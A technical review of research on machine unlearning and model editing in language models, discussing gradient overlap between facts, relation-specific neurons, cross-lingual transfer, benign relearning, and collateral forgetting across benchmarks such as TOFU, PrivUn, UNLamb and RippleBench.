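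The false capitals provide some evidence that the update does something more specific than make the model less inclined to answer with a place name. If it lowered the scores of all place names equally, Madrid and Beijing would lose the same proportion of their probability after "The capital of Spain is", and the loss on each would rise by the same amount. The overlap for Beijing would still be lower than for Madrid, because a wrong answer has a larger output error and so a longer gradient. If the model gave Madrid a probability of 60% and "a" a probability of 40%, the overlap for Beijing would be just under 40%. The measured overlap is 19% for Beijing and 1% or below for the other three false capitals.

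A weaker ability to find the capital of a given country would fit these results better. It would make Madrid less likely after the prompt about Spain without making Beijing less likely. It also agrees with Lv and colleagues' account, in which a single function retrieves the capital of whichever country the prompt names. In English, however, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the progress report's guess that the model forgets how to understand "capital" in this context.

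The model's confidence in each answer might also explain these overlaps. A false capital has a low probability, and "quiet" is only one of many ways to finish a sentence about a library. A model with a billion weights may also give little probability to the correct capital of Rohan. In all these cases the output error resembles the one for "The capital of France is Madrid", with a large push toward an unlikely answer and a push away from the likely one. Confidence might even explain part of the 64% for Kyiv, since many older texts spell the city "Kiev". Distance from France explains the order less well, because China has the same overlap as Spain. An easy test would be to compare each overlap with the probability the model gives the answer.

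If confidence is the reason, facts with low overlap may be less safe than they look, because uncertain facts tend to have longer gradients. If the gradient for Solitude were twice as long as the one for Paris, a 37% overlap would mean 74% as much damage.

Testing a few more sentences would help separate the explanations. "Spain's seat of government is Madrid" expresses nearly the same relation without the word "capital". "The largest city in Spain is Madrid" keeps the answer and much of the template but changes the relation. If the overlap with the Paris fact stayed near 84% for the seat of government and fell sharply for the largest city, that would be good evidence that the overlap comes from the relation.

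### One target fact and one small model

Every comparison is between the Paris fact and another fact, which limits what the results can show about relations in general. Sondej and Yang did not compare "Water contains hydrogen" with "Salt contains sodium", so the overlap between those two might be as high as the overlap between capitals or much lower. The evidence for high overlap within a relation comes only from "capital of", and mainly from three countries.

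The percentages also have no error bars. Repeating the calculation on the same model would give nearly the same numbers, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of facts and model. The percentages for the three real capitals differ by 20 points. A larger sample of countries would show whether 84% is typical, and a larger model might represent individual countries more distinctly.

### Neurons that many facts of one relation need

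*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these limits and examines larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It covers 12 relations, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and the country where a landmark stands. The researchers took their facts from a dataset by Hernandez and colleagues and kept only relations with more than 300 facts, which would exclude national capitals because there are only about 200 countries.

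In this study, a neuron is a single output of one of the weight matrices in an MLP module. The 7-billion-parameter model has 835,584 of them. For each relation, Liu and colleagues set aside 50 facts for testing and used the rest to search for neurons that respond to the relation. They kept the prompts the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. They scored every neuron by how well its average output separated the two groups and selected the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the total.

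To test these neurons, the experimenters set the neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 held-out facts, which shared no people, companies or places with the facts used in the search. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Facts about entirely different things can therefore depend on the same neurons if they share a relation. This is stronger evidence of sharing than cosine similarity between gradients, because the experimenters changed the model directly and measured the effect on its answers.

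Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. This fits Agarwal's finding that the relation takes effect there, several layers before the particular answer does. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including work by Hernandez and colleagues, that extracted vectors for specific functions from the middle layers.

However, switching off a relation's neurons reduced accuracy to zero in only one case, the countries of landmarks in the 13-billion-parameter model. Switching off more neurons made the model lose more facts, and a fact's sensitivity may depend on how often it appears in the pretraining data. So facts of the same relation can depend on the shared neurons to different degrees, much as the facts about Madrid and Kyiv differ in their gradient overlap with the fact about Paris.

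The experiment also has the same weakness as the capital-city comparisons. Liu and colleagues built the search prompts and test prompts for a relation in the same way, as in "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", so some of the selected neurons may respond to the word "CEO" or to the template. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the neurons are in the middle layers and some of them affect the same relation in other languages.

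### Sharing between different relations

Liu and colleagues also counted the neurons shared by each pair of relations. "Mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, but the two sets of facts were largely about the same people. "Occupation" and "position in a sport" shared 297, and their facts had almost no people in common. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 11, or somewhat more if both came mainly from the middle layers.

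They found extensive sharing between relations that start from the same kind of thing, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, and between relations that have the same kind of answer, such as a company's chief executive and a person's father, both answered by a person's name. The type of answer may therefore explain part of the overlap between capitals, although the false capitals suggest that it does not explain all of it.

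The number of shared neurons did not reliably predict the harm, though. Liu and colleagues report that two relations could share many neurons without much interference. The harm could also be one-sided. In both models, switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but switching off the neurons for position did not have a comparable effect on accuracy for the sport. A plausible reason is that naming a position depends on first identifying the sport. Cosine similarity cannot capture this dependence because its value is the same in both directions.

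Some effects were harder to predict. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation made both models worse at naming the continent of a landmark, perhaps because both relations involve location. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the answers for another. For example, its answers about people's mothers improved when the neurons for any one of five other relations were switched off.

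The two models also differed in which relations affected which, even though they had the same training data. In the larger model, most relations were less affected when neurons for other relations were switched off, but switching off the neurons for a landmark's country strongly affected several other relations about location. If two versions of Llama 2 can differ this much, the overlaps from Llama-3.2-1B may not be a good guide to larger models.

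## Gradient overlap with translations, and the role of shared words

Sondej and Yang's four remaining comparisons are with translations of the Paris fact. All four translations overlap less with the target sentence than the English sentences about Madrid, Beijing and Kyiv do, even though the translations state the same fact as the target.

| Language | Prompt | Answer | Words identical to the English | Overlap |
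|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist | Paris | Paris | 54% |
| Spanish | La capital de Francia es | París | capital | 48% |
| Russian | Столица Франции | Париж | none | 16% |
| Portuguese | A capital de França é | Paris | capital, Paris | 4% |

Sondej and Yang attribute the pattern to similar words. The overlap is about 50% only in German and Spanish, where the words for "is" ("ist" and "es") resemble the English word. They conclude that a developer would have to unlearn the fact in other languages too. Sondej and colleagues repeat the similar-words explanation in their later paper.

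*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* had already noted very weak transfer to languages with other alphabets. But the translations count against the paper's guess about the English word "capital", because the German sentence has the highest overlap without containing that word, and the Portuguese sentence has the lowest despite containing it.

Similar spelling cannot have a direct effect, because a language model receives text as token numbers rather than letters, and "is", "ist" and "es" have three different numbers. If their vectors are similar, it is because the model learned during training that the words have similar functions, and it could have learned the same about "é".

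The German figure also lacks a baseline, because Sondej and Yang did not compare the English Paris fact with a German sentence about another capital, or about salt. If "Die Hauptstadt von Spanien ist Madrid" overlapped with the English Paris fact by 50%, nearly all of the 54% would come from the relation and the sentence form rather than the fact about France. The Portuguese translation overlaps with the English Paris fact less than the English sentence "Salt contains sodium" does.

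### Why Portuguese overlaps least

The Spanish and Portuguese prompts match almost word for word, yet the gradient overlap is 48% for Spanish and 4% for Portuguese. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) proposes that the pair France–Paris transfers easily from English to French because both names are identical in the two languages. Portuguese spells "Paris" as English does, while Spanish spells both names differently, so Portuguese should have the higher overlap if this explanation is right.

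The low overlap for Portuguese probably has more to do with this sentence, or this small model, than with the language itself. *ECLeKTic* (2025), which tests whether a model can use knowledge from one language to answer in another, reports high transfer among German, English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian.

Shared vocabulary seems to help transfer between languages on average. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compared bilingual models that differed in which tokens their two languages shared. With no shared tokens, models were substantially worse at applying a skill learned in English to the other language. Shared tokens with similar meanings helped far more than other shared tokens, except for Spanish and German, where the two kinds helped about equally. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) likewise links vocabulary overlap to how consistently models answer factual questions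 across languages. However, *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) found that transfer between English and Spanish held up in phonetic spelling, even though the two languages then had less vocabulary in common. These results concern performance over many examples, so a single sentence could easily be an exception.

Sondej and Yang do not say why Portuguese differs so much from Spanish. The explanations that follow are conjectures.

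The most obvious candidate is the token just before the answer, where the model makes its prediction. "É" is a single accented letter, and the same token may also begin longer words in Portuguese and French. The activation for "is" might therefore be more similar to those for "ist" and "es" than to the one for "É". But by the middle layers, the vector at that position also carries much information from the rest of the sentence, so the token itself may matter less than this suggests.

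Tokenisation could matter elsewhere in the sentence. The model may read "França" in more pieces than "France", which would change where it gathers information about the country. It may also read "París" or "Париж" in pieces, and the gradient would then include a contribution from the easily guessed ending. Splitting the answer can't explain the Portuguese result, though, because the Portuguese answer is the same word as the English one.

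The Portuguese wording "de França" is normal in Portugal, but Brazilians usually write "da França". If most of the Portuguese text in the model's training data is Brazilian, the wording may be slightly unusual for the model. In the English comparisons, however, awkward wording went with a drop of only about 2 points, so it would have to have a much larger effect here.

Finally, the model may not expect "Paris" after "é", since the sentence could just as well continue with "uma cidade" ("a city"). An unexpected answer has a different output gradient, which alone can remove the overlap. With "The capital of France is Madrid", for example, the overlap was −5% even though the prompt was identical. This explanation fits the finding in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) that the internal representations of English sentences were slightly more similar to those of their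 translations than to those of English paraphrases. If Llama-3.2-1B also represents translations this similarly, the lower overlap more likely comes from differences in the output gradients.

Simple measurements would help decide between these conjectures:

- The probability of the answer in each language would show whether the model expects "Paris" less in Portuguese.
- Separate cosines for the activations and the output gradients at the last position would show which of the two is responsible.
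- Replacing the verb with a colon in every language, as in "Capital of France: Paris" and "Capital de França: Paris", would put the same token before the answer. If Portuguese then rose to the Spanish level, "é" would be the likely cause.
- Changing "de França" to "da França" would test the wording.

Italian would be a useful addition because its word for "is" is "è".

### Madrid is closer than any translation

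For someone who wants to remove the Paris fact in every language and keep the Madrid fact, these overlaps are in the wrong order.

Suppose all the gradients are equally long and a developer trains only on the English sentence, in steps small enough for the first-order result to hold. For each rise of 1 in the loss on the German sentence, the loss on Madrid rises by 0.84/0.54, or about 1.6. It rises by 1.75 for each rise of 1 on the Spanish sentence, by 5.25 for Russian and by 21 for Portuguese. Changing the step size scales the effects on Madrid and on the translations by the same factor, so the developer has to change the direction of the update to change these ratios.

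One way is to remove the part of the update that overlaps with Madrid's gradient. How much of the effect on German would survive depends on a number that Sondej and Yang did not report, the overlap x between the German Paris sentence and the English Madrid sentence. With equally long gradients, the filtered update affects the German sentence

(0.54 − 0.84x) / (1 − 0.84²)

times as strongly as the English one. This is 41% if x is 0.5, 12% if x is 0.6, and slightly negative if x is 0.65. Protecting Madrid could therefore leave the German fact almost untouched, if the update reaches German mainly through what all sentences about capitals have in common.

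Sondej and Yang suggest another remedy, adding the translations to the forget set. But if German facts about capitals overlap with each other as much as English ones do, the German update would damage "Die Hauptstadt von Spanien ist Madrid". The developer would then need to protect the fact about Madrid in every language.

The low overlaps for Portuguese and Russian help someone who wants to remove the fact only in English. The 54% overlap for German is a problem, and the 84% for Madrid is still the largest one.

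### "Cheese" and "fromage"

Sondej and Yang see a parallel in model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats one MLP weight matrix as a lookup table that maps a vector for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to a vector containing facts about it. It finds an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as Rome instead of Paris, and then adds an outer product to the matrix so that the subject's vector produces this output.

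Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, used ROME to change the source of cheese in GPT-2 from cow's milk to "cow's poop". The edit did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese. Thibodeau concluded that ROME mostly edits what the model associates with particular tokens, and that "cheese" and "fromage" would need separate edits.

The edit sometimes spread to other English words. When Thibodeau tried "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", the answer changed for some of them, and the probability of "milk" fell even where it remained the more likely answer. So the edit affected related facts in English but not the French name for the same thing, the same order as in the Paris comparisons. Editing "cheddar" changed the score of "milk" more for "cheese" than for "cheddar" itself.

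Exact words mattered within English too. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, GPT-2 answered "French" whenever the prompt contained his name, but "Spanish" when the prompt called him the founder of Amazon.

An outer-product update explains this fairly well. As with a gradient step, the change carries over to words with similar activations, but ROME uses an update that disturbs other inputs as little as possible. Gradient ascent does not limit this disturbance, which may be why the German and Spanish translations overlap with the Paris fact.

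Thibodeau's test is weak evidence about languages in general. It used one French word and GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text, so the model may never have firmly connected "fromage" with cheese. Thibodeau also warns that the results varied with the prompt and the edit, and that a proper answer would need many more tests.

### Same topic or same sentence form

Neither the gradient comparisons nor the ROME edits involve unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used unlearned models to test the role of sentence form in benign relearning, in which a model recovers unlearned information after training on harmless text that does not contain it.

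An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that training on text about the same topic as the forgotten material restores the most of it. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's topical sets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about the character.

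They then built two relearning sets that separate topic from form more cleanly. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors and unlearned 10 of them. The targets were the questions asking for an author's full name. One set contained all the other questions about the same authors, and the other contained full-name questions about authors from the retain set.

| Set | Example | Similarity to the targets |
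|---|---|---|
| Targets | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City …? | |
| Same topic | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 |
| Same form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei …? | 0.45 |

The similarity is based on the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence).

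The same-form set is also much closer to the targets on two measures of grammar, one using sequences of word types and the other using parse trees.

Training on the same-form set restored the forgotten names, but training on the same-topic set did not. The table shows how often the model gave the exact full name.

| Steps of further training | Same topic | Same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
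| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The same-topic set's failure is striking because its questions and answers contain the forgotten names. As a control, Yoon and colleagues took a model that had never seen the 10 authors and trained it on each set. It never produced a target name, so the recovered names must have remained in the unlearned model.

The same-form set also restored more after NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set. It suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but relearning could restore them completely. Training the model to refuse or to answer "I don't know" was even less durable, and recovery was nearly complete within a few steps. The same-form set also brought back forgotten names in Phi-1.5, a smaller model.

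However, the TOFU experiment does not separate sentence form from relation type, because every question in the same-form set asks for the same kind of fact as the targets, namely who was born in a given place on a given date. The sentences about capitals have the same problem.

Two further experiments help somewhat. The first used ten trivia questions about Harry Potter, a subject Llama-2-7B knows from pretraining. Questions of the same form about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", had a strong effect. Prose about Harry Potter had little effect, even though it at least partly answered five of the ten questions. But some of the scores, which GPT-4o assigned for how well each response answered the question, rose above the original model's, so part of the improvement may come from practice at answering trivia questions.

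The second experiment used a passage about ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues kept its sentence structure but replaced the informative words with unrelated ones, so that an enzyme family became a family of "stalactites". After gradient ascent on biology texts, about 24 training steps on this nonsense restored almost all of the model's performance on questions about the original passage. Nonsense written in the form of the test questions helped much less. This experiment is better evidence for the role of sentence form because the altered sentences no longer state the original relations. However, they still contained the abbreviation "ACE", so they weren't entirely free of the topic.

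### Similar gradients, and what similarity of form means

Yoon and colleagues also averaged the unlearned model's last-token hidden states and loss gradients over each set, then computed their cosine similarity to the target set's averages. By both measures, the same-form set was much closer to the target set than the same-topic set was, after all three unlearning methods. The same-form set also restored more names.

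These cosines are not comparable with the overlaps between single sentences, because averaging increases the relative weight of what the gradients share, as a large forget set does. For example, if two sets each contain 10 facts with equally long gradients, and every pair of facts overlaps by 0.1, the cosine between the two averages is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

The edit-based measure does not order the translations correctly when applied to the whole prompt. Compared with "The capital of France is", the Spanish prompt has a similarity of 0.67, the Portuguese 0.63, the German 0.52 and the Russian close to 0. By this measure, Portuguese should overlap almost as much as Spanish, and more than German. Applied only to the word for "is", the measure gives 0.67 for "ist", 0.5 for "es" and 0 for "é", which matches the observed order of German, Spanish and Portuguese. This match is a reason to run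 the colon test, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three languages and the word was chosen after seeing the result.

### Varying the sentences in the forget set

Questions about other authors brought back a forgotten name because the model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer, and questions of the same form restored it. TOFU's answers are whole sentences, which Yoon and colleagues divided into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the template more than the loss on the name. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time.

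This effect may be weaker for the Paris fact, because Sondej and Yang's loss directly penalises only the answer tokens, not the template tokens. Their update can still damage how the model uses the prompt.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues varied the form of the questions before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in a different style, for example by remarking that someone born in Kuwait City had become a known author and then asking who it was. They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other, and left the answers unchanged. The similarity between the forget set and the same-form relearning set fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

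After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, training on the same-form set no longer brought any names back. Supplying the start of the answer revealed 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none at later checkpoints. The losses on the template and the name were now about equal. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o, a much larger model.

The varied questions also reduced the damage to other knowledge. The table gives the average of three scores, and a higher average is better. The scores measure the wording of the model's answers, the probability of the correct answer, and its probability relative to wrong answers.

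| Knowledge tested | Original questions | Varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors in the retain set | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The improvement was greatest for the other invented authors, whose questions are most like those in the forget set. This fits the idea that a uniform forget set concentrates the update on what its sentences share. Yoon and colleagues give a simpler reason: the varied questions needed fewer steps to remove the names, which left less time for damage. Much of the damage still remained, as the average probability of a correct answer about the retained authors rose only from 0.4% to 6%.

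## Which other facts are lost when models are actually unlearned

Gradient overlaps predict only the effect of one small step, so researchers have compared them with what models actually lose. Early comparisons came from model editing.

### Gradient overlap and the spread of an edit

Some facts should change along with an edited one. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also name Arabic as his language. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gradient overlap predicts how well a model makes these related changes. The study edited Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 XL with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, and took its questions from RippleEdits, a benchmark that lists the consequences of each edit.

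The model tended to do better on a consequence when it overlapped more with the edited fact. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for points on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend, reached 0.85. This may overstate the relation, because the points formed two clusters, which can produce a high correlation even if overlap predicts little within either one. Overlap also predicted some illogical changes. After the edit, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the plain and negated sentences were very similar.

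RippleEdits also contains questions whose answers an edit should not change, just as unlearning Paris should not affect Madrid. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the overlap and the change in log-probability for these answers. They conclude that the overlap is relevant specifically where knowledge should change. This counts as a failed prediction for collateral forgetting, but it may not be decisive, because an edit can make an unrelated answer either more or less likely, and the two effects could cancel out.

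Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, edited one fact and measured how much the log-probability of a second fact's answer changed, in either direction. They did this for 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B) with five editing methods. Gradient overlap had a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, of 0.31 to 0.60 with the size of this change. A simpler predictor, the cosine between the two facts' hidden states at one middle layer, taken at the last token of the subject, had a higher correlation of 0.70 to 0.85. All these figures may be somewhat high because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of damage, which makes any correlation easier to see.

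Hidden states probably did better because of how the editing methods work. ROME and its successors do not take gradient steps, and their changes affect another fact to the extent that its subject has a similar activation, which is almost exactly what the cosine of the hidden states measures. The effect of gradient ascent also depends on the output gradients, so testing the gradient account requires models that have gone through unlearning.

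### Private details in the Enron emails

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then unlearned some of the personal details in the emails, such as email addresses, and asked the model about the others. Every question used the template "Tell me the [kind of detail] of [person]".

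Before unlearning, the model gave the correct detail 14.5% of the time. After gradient ascent on 20% of the details, it gave 0.5% of those correctly and 0.4% of the other 80%. Unlearning only 5% of the details also brought both figures below 1%. Chen and colleagues see some benefit in this spread, because a developer rarely has a complete list of the private details in a training set. But if only the people whose details were in the 20% had asked for erasure, the loss of the other details would be collateral forgetting.

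Some untargeted details lost more probability than others. For each one, Chen and colleagues computed the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of the targeted details, which is proportional to a first-order estimate of the damage from one unlearning step. The Pearson correlation between this inner product and the actual fall in log-probability was 0.73 after gradient ascent and 0.55 after NPO. A correlation of 0.73 means that the first-order estimate accounts for about half of the variation, which is a good result given that the facts all share a template and the model went through many steps of unlearning.

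The similarity of hidden states was a much weaker predictor, with no meaningful correlation at the first layer and at most 0.36 at the last. This comparison slightly favours the gradients, because their inner product includes their lengths, whereas the researchers compared hidden states by cosine alone. The length of the email addresses could also raise the gradient correlation, since a longer address has more tokens over which to lose log-probability and may have a longer gradient for the same reason. Repeating the test with the cosine between gradients would show how much of the 0.73 correlation comes from their direction.

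Chen and colleagues also checked whether forgetting spreads between people who emailed each other, and found no correlation (−0.05). They conclude that how private details are forgotten depends on gradients, not meaningful relations. This conclusion seems too strong. Knowing who someone emails doesn't reveal their phone number, so the email network is a poor test of whether meaning matters.

When one fact follows from another, unlearning the first can also weaken recall of the second. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 12 people with ten attributes each and wrote two linked facts for every attribute, for example that John has diabetes and that he needs regular insulin injections. They taught both facts to a Llama-2-7B chat model, then used gradient ascent to unlearn the first of each pair. Recall of the second fell too, although it stopped falling toward the end of the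 run. They attribute this to the part of the update that points along the second fact's gradient, which is the same first-order account. The result fits that account but hardly tests it, because it averages over all the pairs and does not show whether pairs with more gradient overlap lost more.

### Well-known and obscure facts

Invented people and leaked emails enter a model through fine-tuning, but a well-known fact such as the capital of France appears many times in pretraining, which might make it harder to remove cleanly. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called UNLamb to test this. Its 11,600 questions come from PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata entities, and are ranked by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The researchers unlearned either the best-known or the most obscure 5%, 10% or 15% of the facts.

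Each answer's score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced in the right order. The table shows how many points out of 100 Llama-3.1-8B lost after unlearning 10% of the questions, with separate results for retained facts that share a subject or an answer with a targeted fact.

| Unlearned facts and method | Targeted facts | Same subject | Same answer | All retained facts |
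|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, gradient ascent | 81 | 68 | 43 | 58 |
| Well-known, NPO | 59 | 23 | 16 | 16 |
| Well-known, RMU | 12 | 61 | 29 | 39 |
| Well-known, gradient difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure, gradient ascent | 34 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Obscure, NPO | 21 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Obscure, RMU | 24 | 46 | 39 | 37 |
| Obscure, gradient difference | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that well-known facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. Gradient ascent on well-known facts was destructive. In one example, the unlearned model gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette".

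However, the runs on well-known facts also removed far more of their targets, so the comparison is not fair. With NPO, the retained facts lost about 0.27 points for every point lost by well-known targets, and 0.26 for every point lost by obscure ones. With gradient ascent, the ratios were 0.72 and 0.36, but damage from gradient ascent grows quickly during a run. In a run on the best-known 15% with a third of the learning rate, the targets lost 50 points and the retained facts lost 15, a ratio of 0.30. At similar amounts of forgetting, removing well-known facts may therefore do no more damage to retained facts than removing obscure ones.

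Which facts are harder to remove also depends on the model. Under the same settings, gradient ascent lowered the score on well-known facts far more than the score on obscure ones in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma 7B, the score on well-known facts fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score on obscure ones fell from 0.46 to 0.25.

Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the questions before unlearning, which further complicates the comparison. On the 15% sets, the original Llama 8B model scored 0.54 for well-known facts and 0.05 for obscure ones, and fine-tuning raised both to nearly 1. So the experiment largely compares facts from pretraining with facts the model had just learned.

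In UNLamb, sharing a subject or an answer with a targeted fact made the damage to a retained fact worse in some runs and hardly mattered in others. The retained facts as a whole were usually damaged almost as much. Yet after gradient ascent on the well-known facts, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. The losses were thus mostly on short factual questions like the targeted ones, whatever their topic. This would be expected if the update mainly affected features common to all such questions, although four-option exam questions may also be easier to answer correctly with damaged knowledge.

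### Damage at increasing distance from a topic

Retain sets usually give little information about how closely a damaged fact was related to the target. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage varies with semantic distance from the target. They extracted 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP and ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, using vectors from a separate text-embedding model. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, giving 352,961 different questions.

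The distances are rough but meaningful. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the third-closest article was about the anthrax bacterium and the seventh was about a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. For Agent Orange, the closest article was about an album of that name. When workers saw one close and one distant article, they picked the closer one 85–97% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. In all eight, accuracy dropped most near the target and less with distance, but how much it recovered varied widely by method. With ELM, a method for erasing concepts, accuracy recovered smoothly on more distant topics. With gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering, the drops were steep and persisted at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU showed only minimal losses,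 so a general exam can miss much of this damage.

The curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM's curve was nearly identical in Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, and so was RMU's in Llama and Zephyr. This is consistent with the gradient account, in which the method determines the direction of the update and the model determines which other facts share it. An overlap measured once in the original model therefore cannot predict the damage from every method. The damage also depends on when unlearning stops, because accuracy fell steadily under RMU but dropped sharply and then partly recovered under ELM.

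Even the closest topics lost much less than the original WMDP questions did. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that current methods suppress particular phrasings instead of the underlying concepts. Question difficulty could also contribute, because WMDP covers specialised hazards and the new questions are about facts from an encyclopedia.

These curves are limited evidence about collateral forgetting because, as in other WMDP tests, there is no retrained model to compare with, and because the researchers measured similarity of subject matter, not of gradients. Topics close to the target probably have more similar gradients, but someone would have to compute the gradients to know whether their similarity explains the curves.

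### Six models that separate biology to different degrees

The comparisons so far are between facts or topics within the same model. Facts that share more with the target may also differ from other facts in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that sharing causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same English Wikipedia articles, varying how far each model separates biology from everything else.

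The training method is selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During masked training, the examples fell into three groups:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, updated only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
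- The remaining articles updated all the weights as usual.

The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. SGTM was designed for developers to delete the reserved weights after training, which would remove biology in one step. Wybitul and colleagues kept those weights because they only wanted models with different degrees of entanglement.

To check the entanglement, they passed test articles through each model and averaged the final hidden states of each passage into one vector, which gave one cloud of points for biology and another for the retained topics. They compared the clouds using three measures. The first divides the spread within the clouds by the separation between them. The second is the distance between the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation. The third projects both clouds onto random lines and measures how far the points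 of one would have to move to match the other. Biology moved away from the other topics on all three measures as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, none of which used information about the reserved weights. The first combined ordinary training on the retained topics with weighted gradient ascent, a method from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that weakens as the model forgets. The second, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on the retained topics while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third was RMU. They stopped each run soon after the loss on biology exceeded that of a model trained without any biology.

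They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much less the most separated models lost than the model with no masking. The adjacent topics are medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods neither targeted nor protected.

| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
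| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, error bars overlap | slightly lower, error bars overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. The models with at least 60% masking formed one group and the others formed a second, more damaged group, the same grouping seen in the measures of separation. The RMU result is less regular, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also did very little damage in any model, about a hundredth of the damage WDR did, which may be why no order was visible for the adjacent topics.

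WDR's weak result is consistent with the gradient account. WDR never trains on biology text, so it has no biology gradient to overlap with the others. It can benefit from separation only indirectly, if weights that matter mainly for biology can change more freely than weights that the retained topics need.

The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the models. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that masking may have changed other properties besides entanglement. The most obvious one is location, because SGTM concentrates biology in a small set of weights by design. This might make biology easier to remove even if the representations still overlapped. That possibility matters for the claim that shared representations cause the collateral forgetting. It hardly affects the gradient account, because the gradients of two sets of facts that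 depend on different weights have a small inner product whether or not the representations overlap.

There was also only one model for each amount of masking. The error bars come from repeating the unlearning five times, so they do not include differences between training runs. Those differences may fully explain the odd RMU result at 20%.

### Longer training and lower gradient overlap

Wybitul and colleagues measured how separate the representations were, not how much the gradients overlapped. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) measured gradient overlap directly, mainly in image classifiers. Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Liang and Li compared networks from before and after this jump on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. They made each network forget 15% or 50% of the training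 images in two of the classes.

The overlap between the gradients of the forget and retain sets fell from 0.999 to 0.43 in a residual network and from 0.99 to 0.52 in a simpler convolutional network. The similarity between the two sets' final-layer representations also fell, from 0.46 to 0.13. Liang and Li report that the grokked networks forgot more and kept higher accuracy on retained images.

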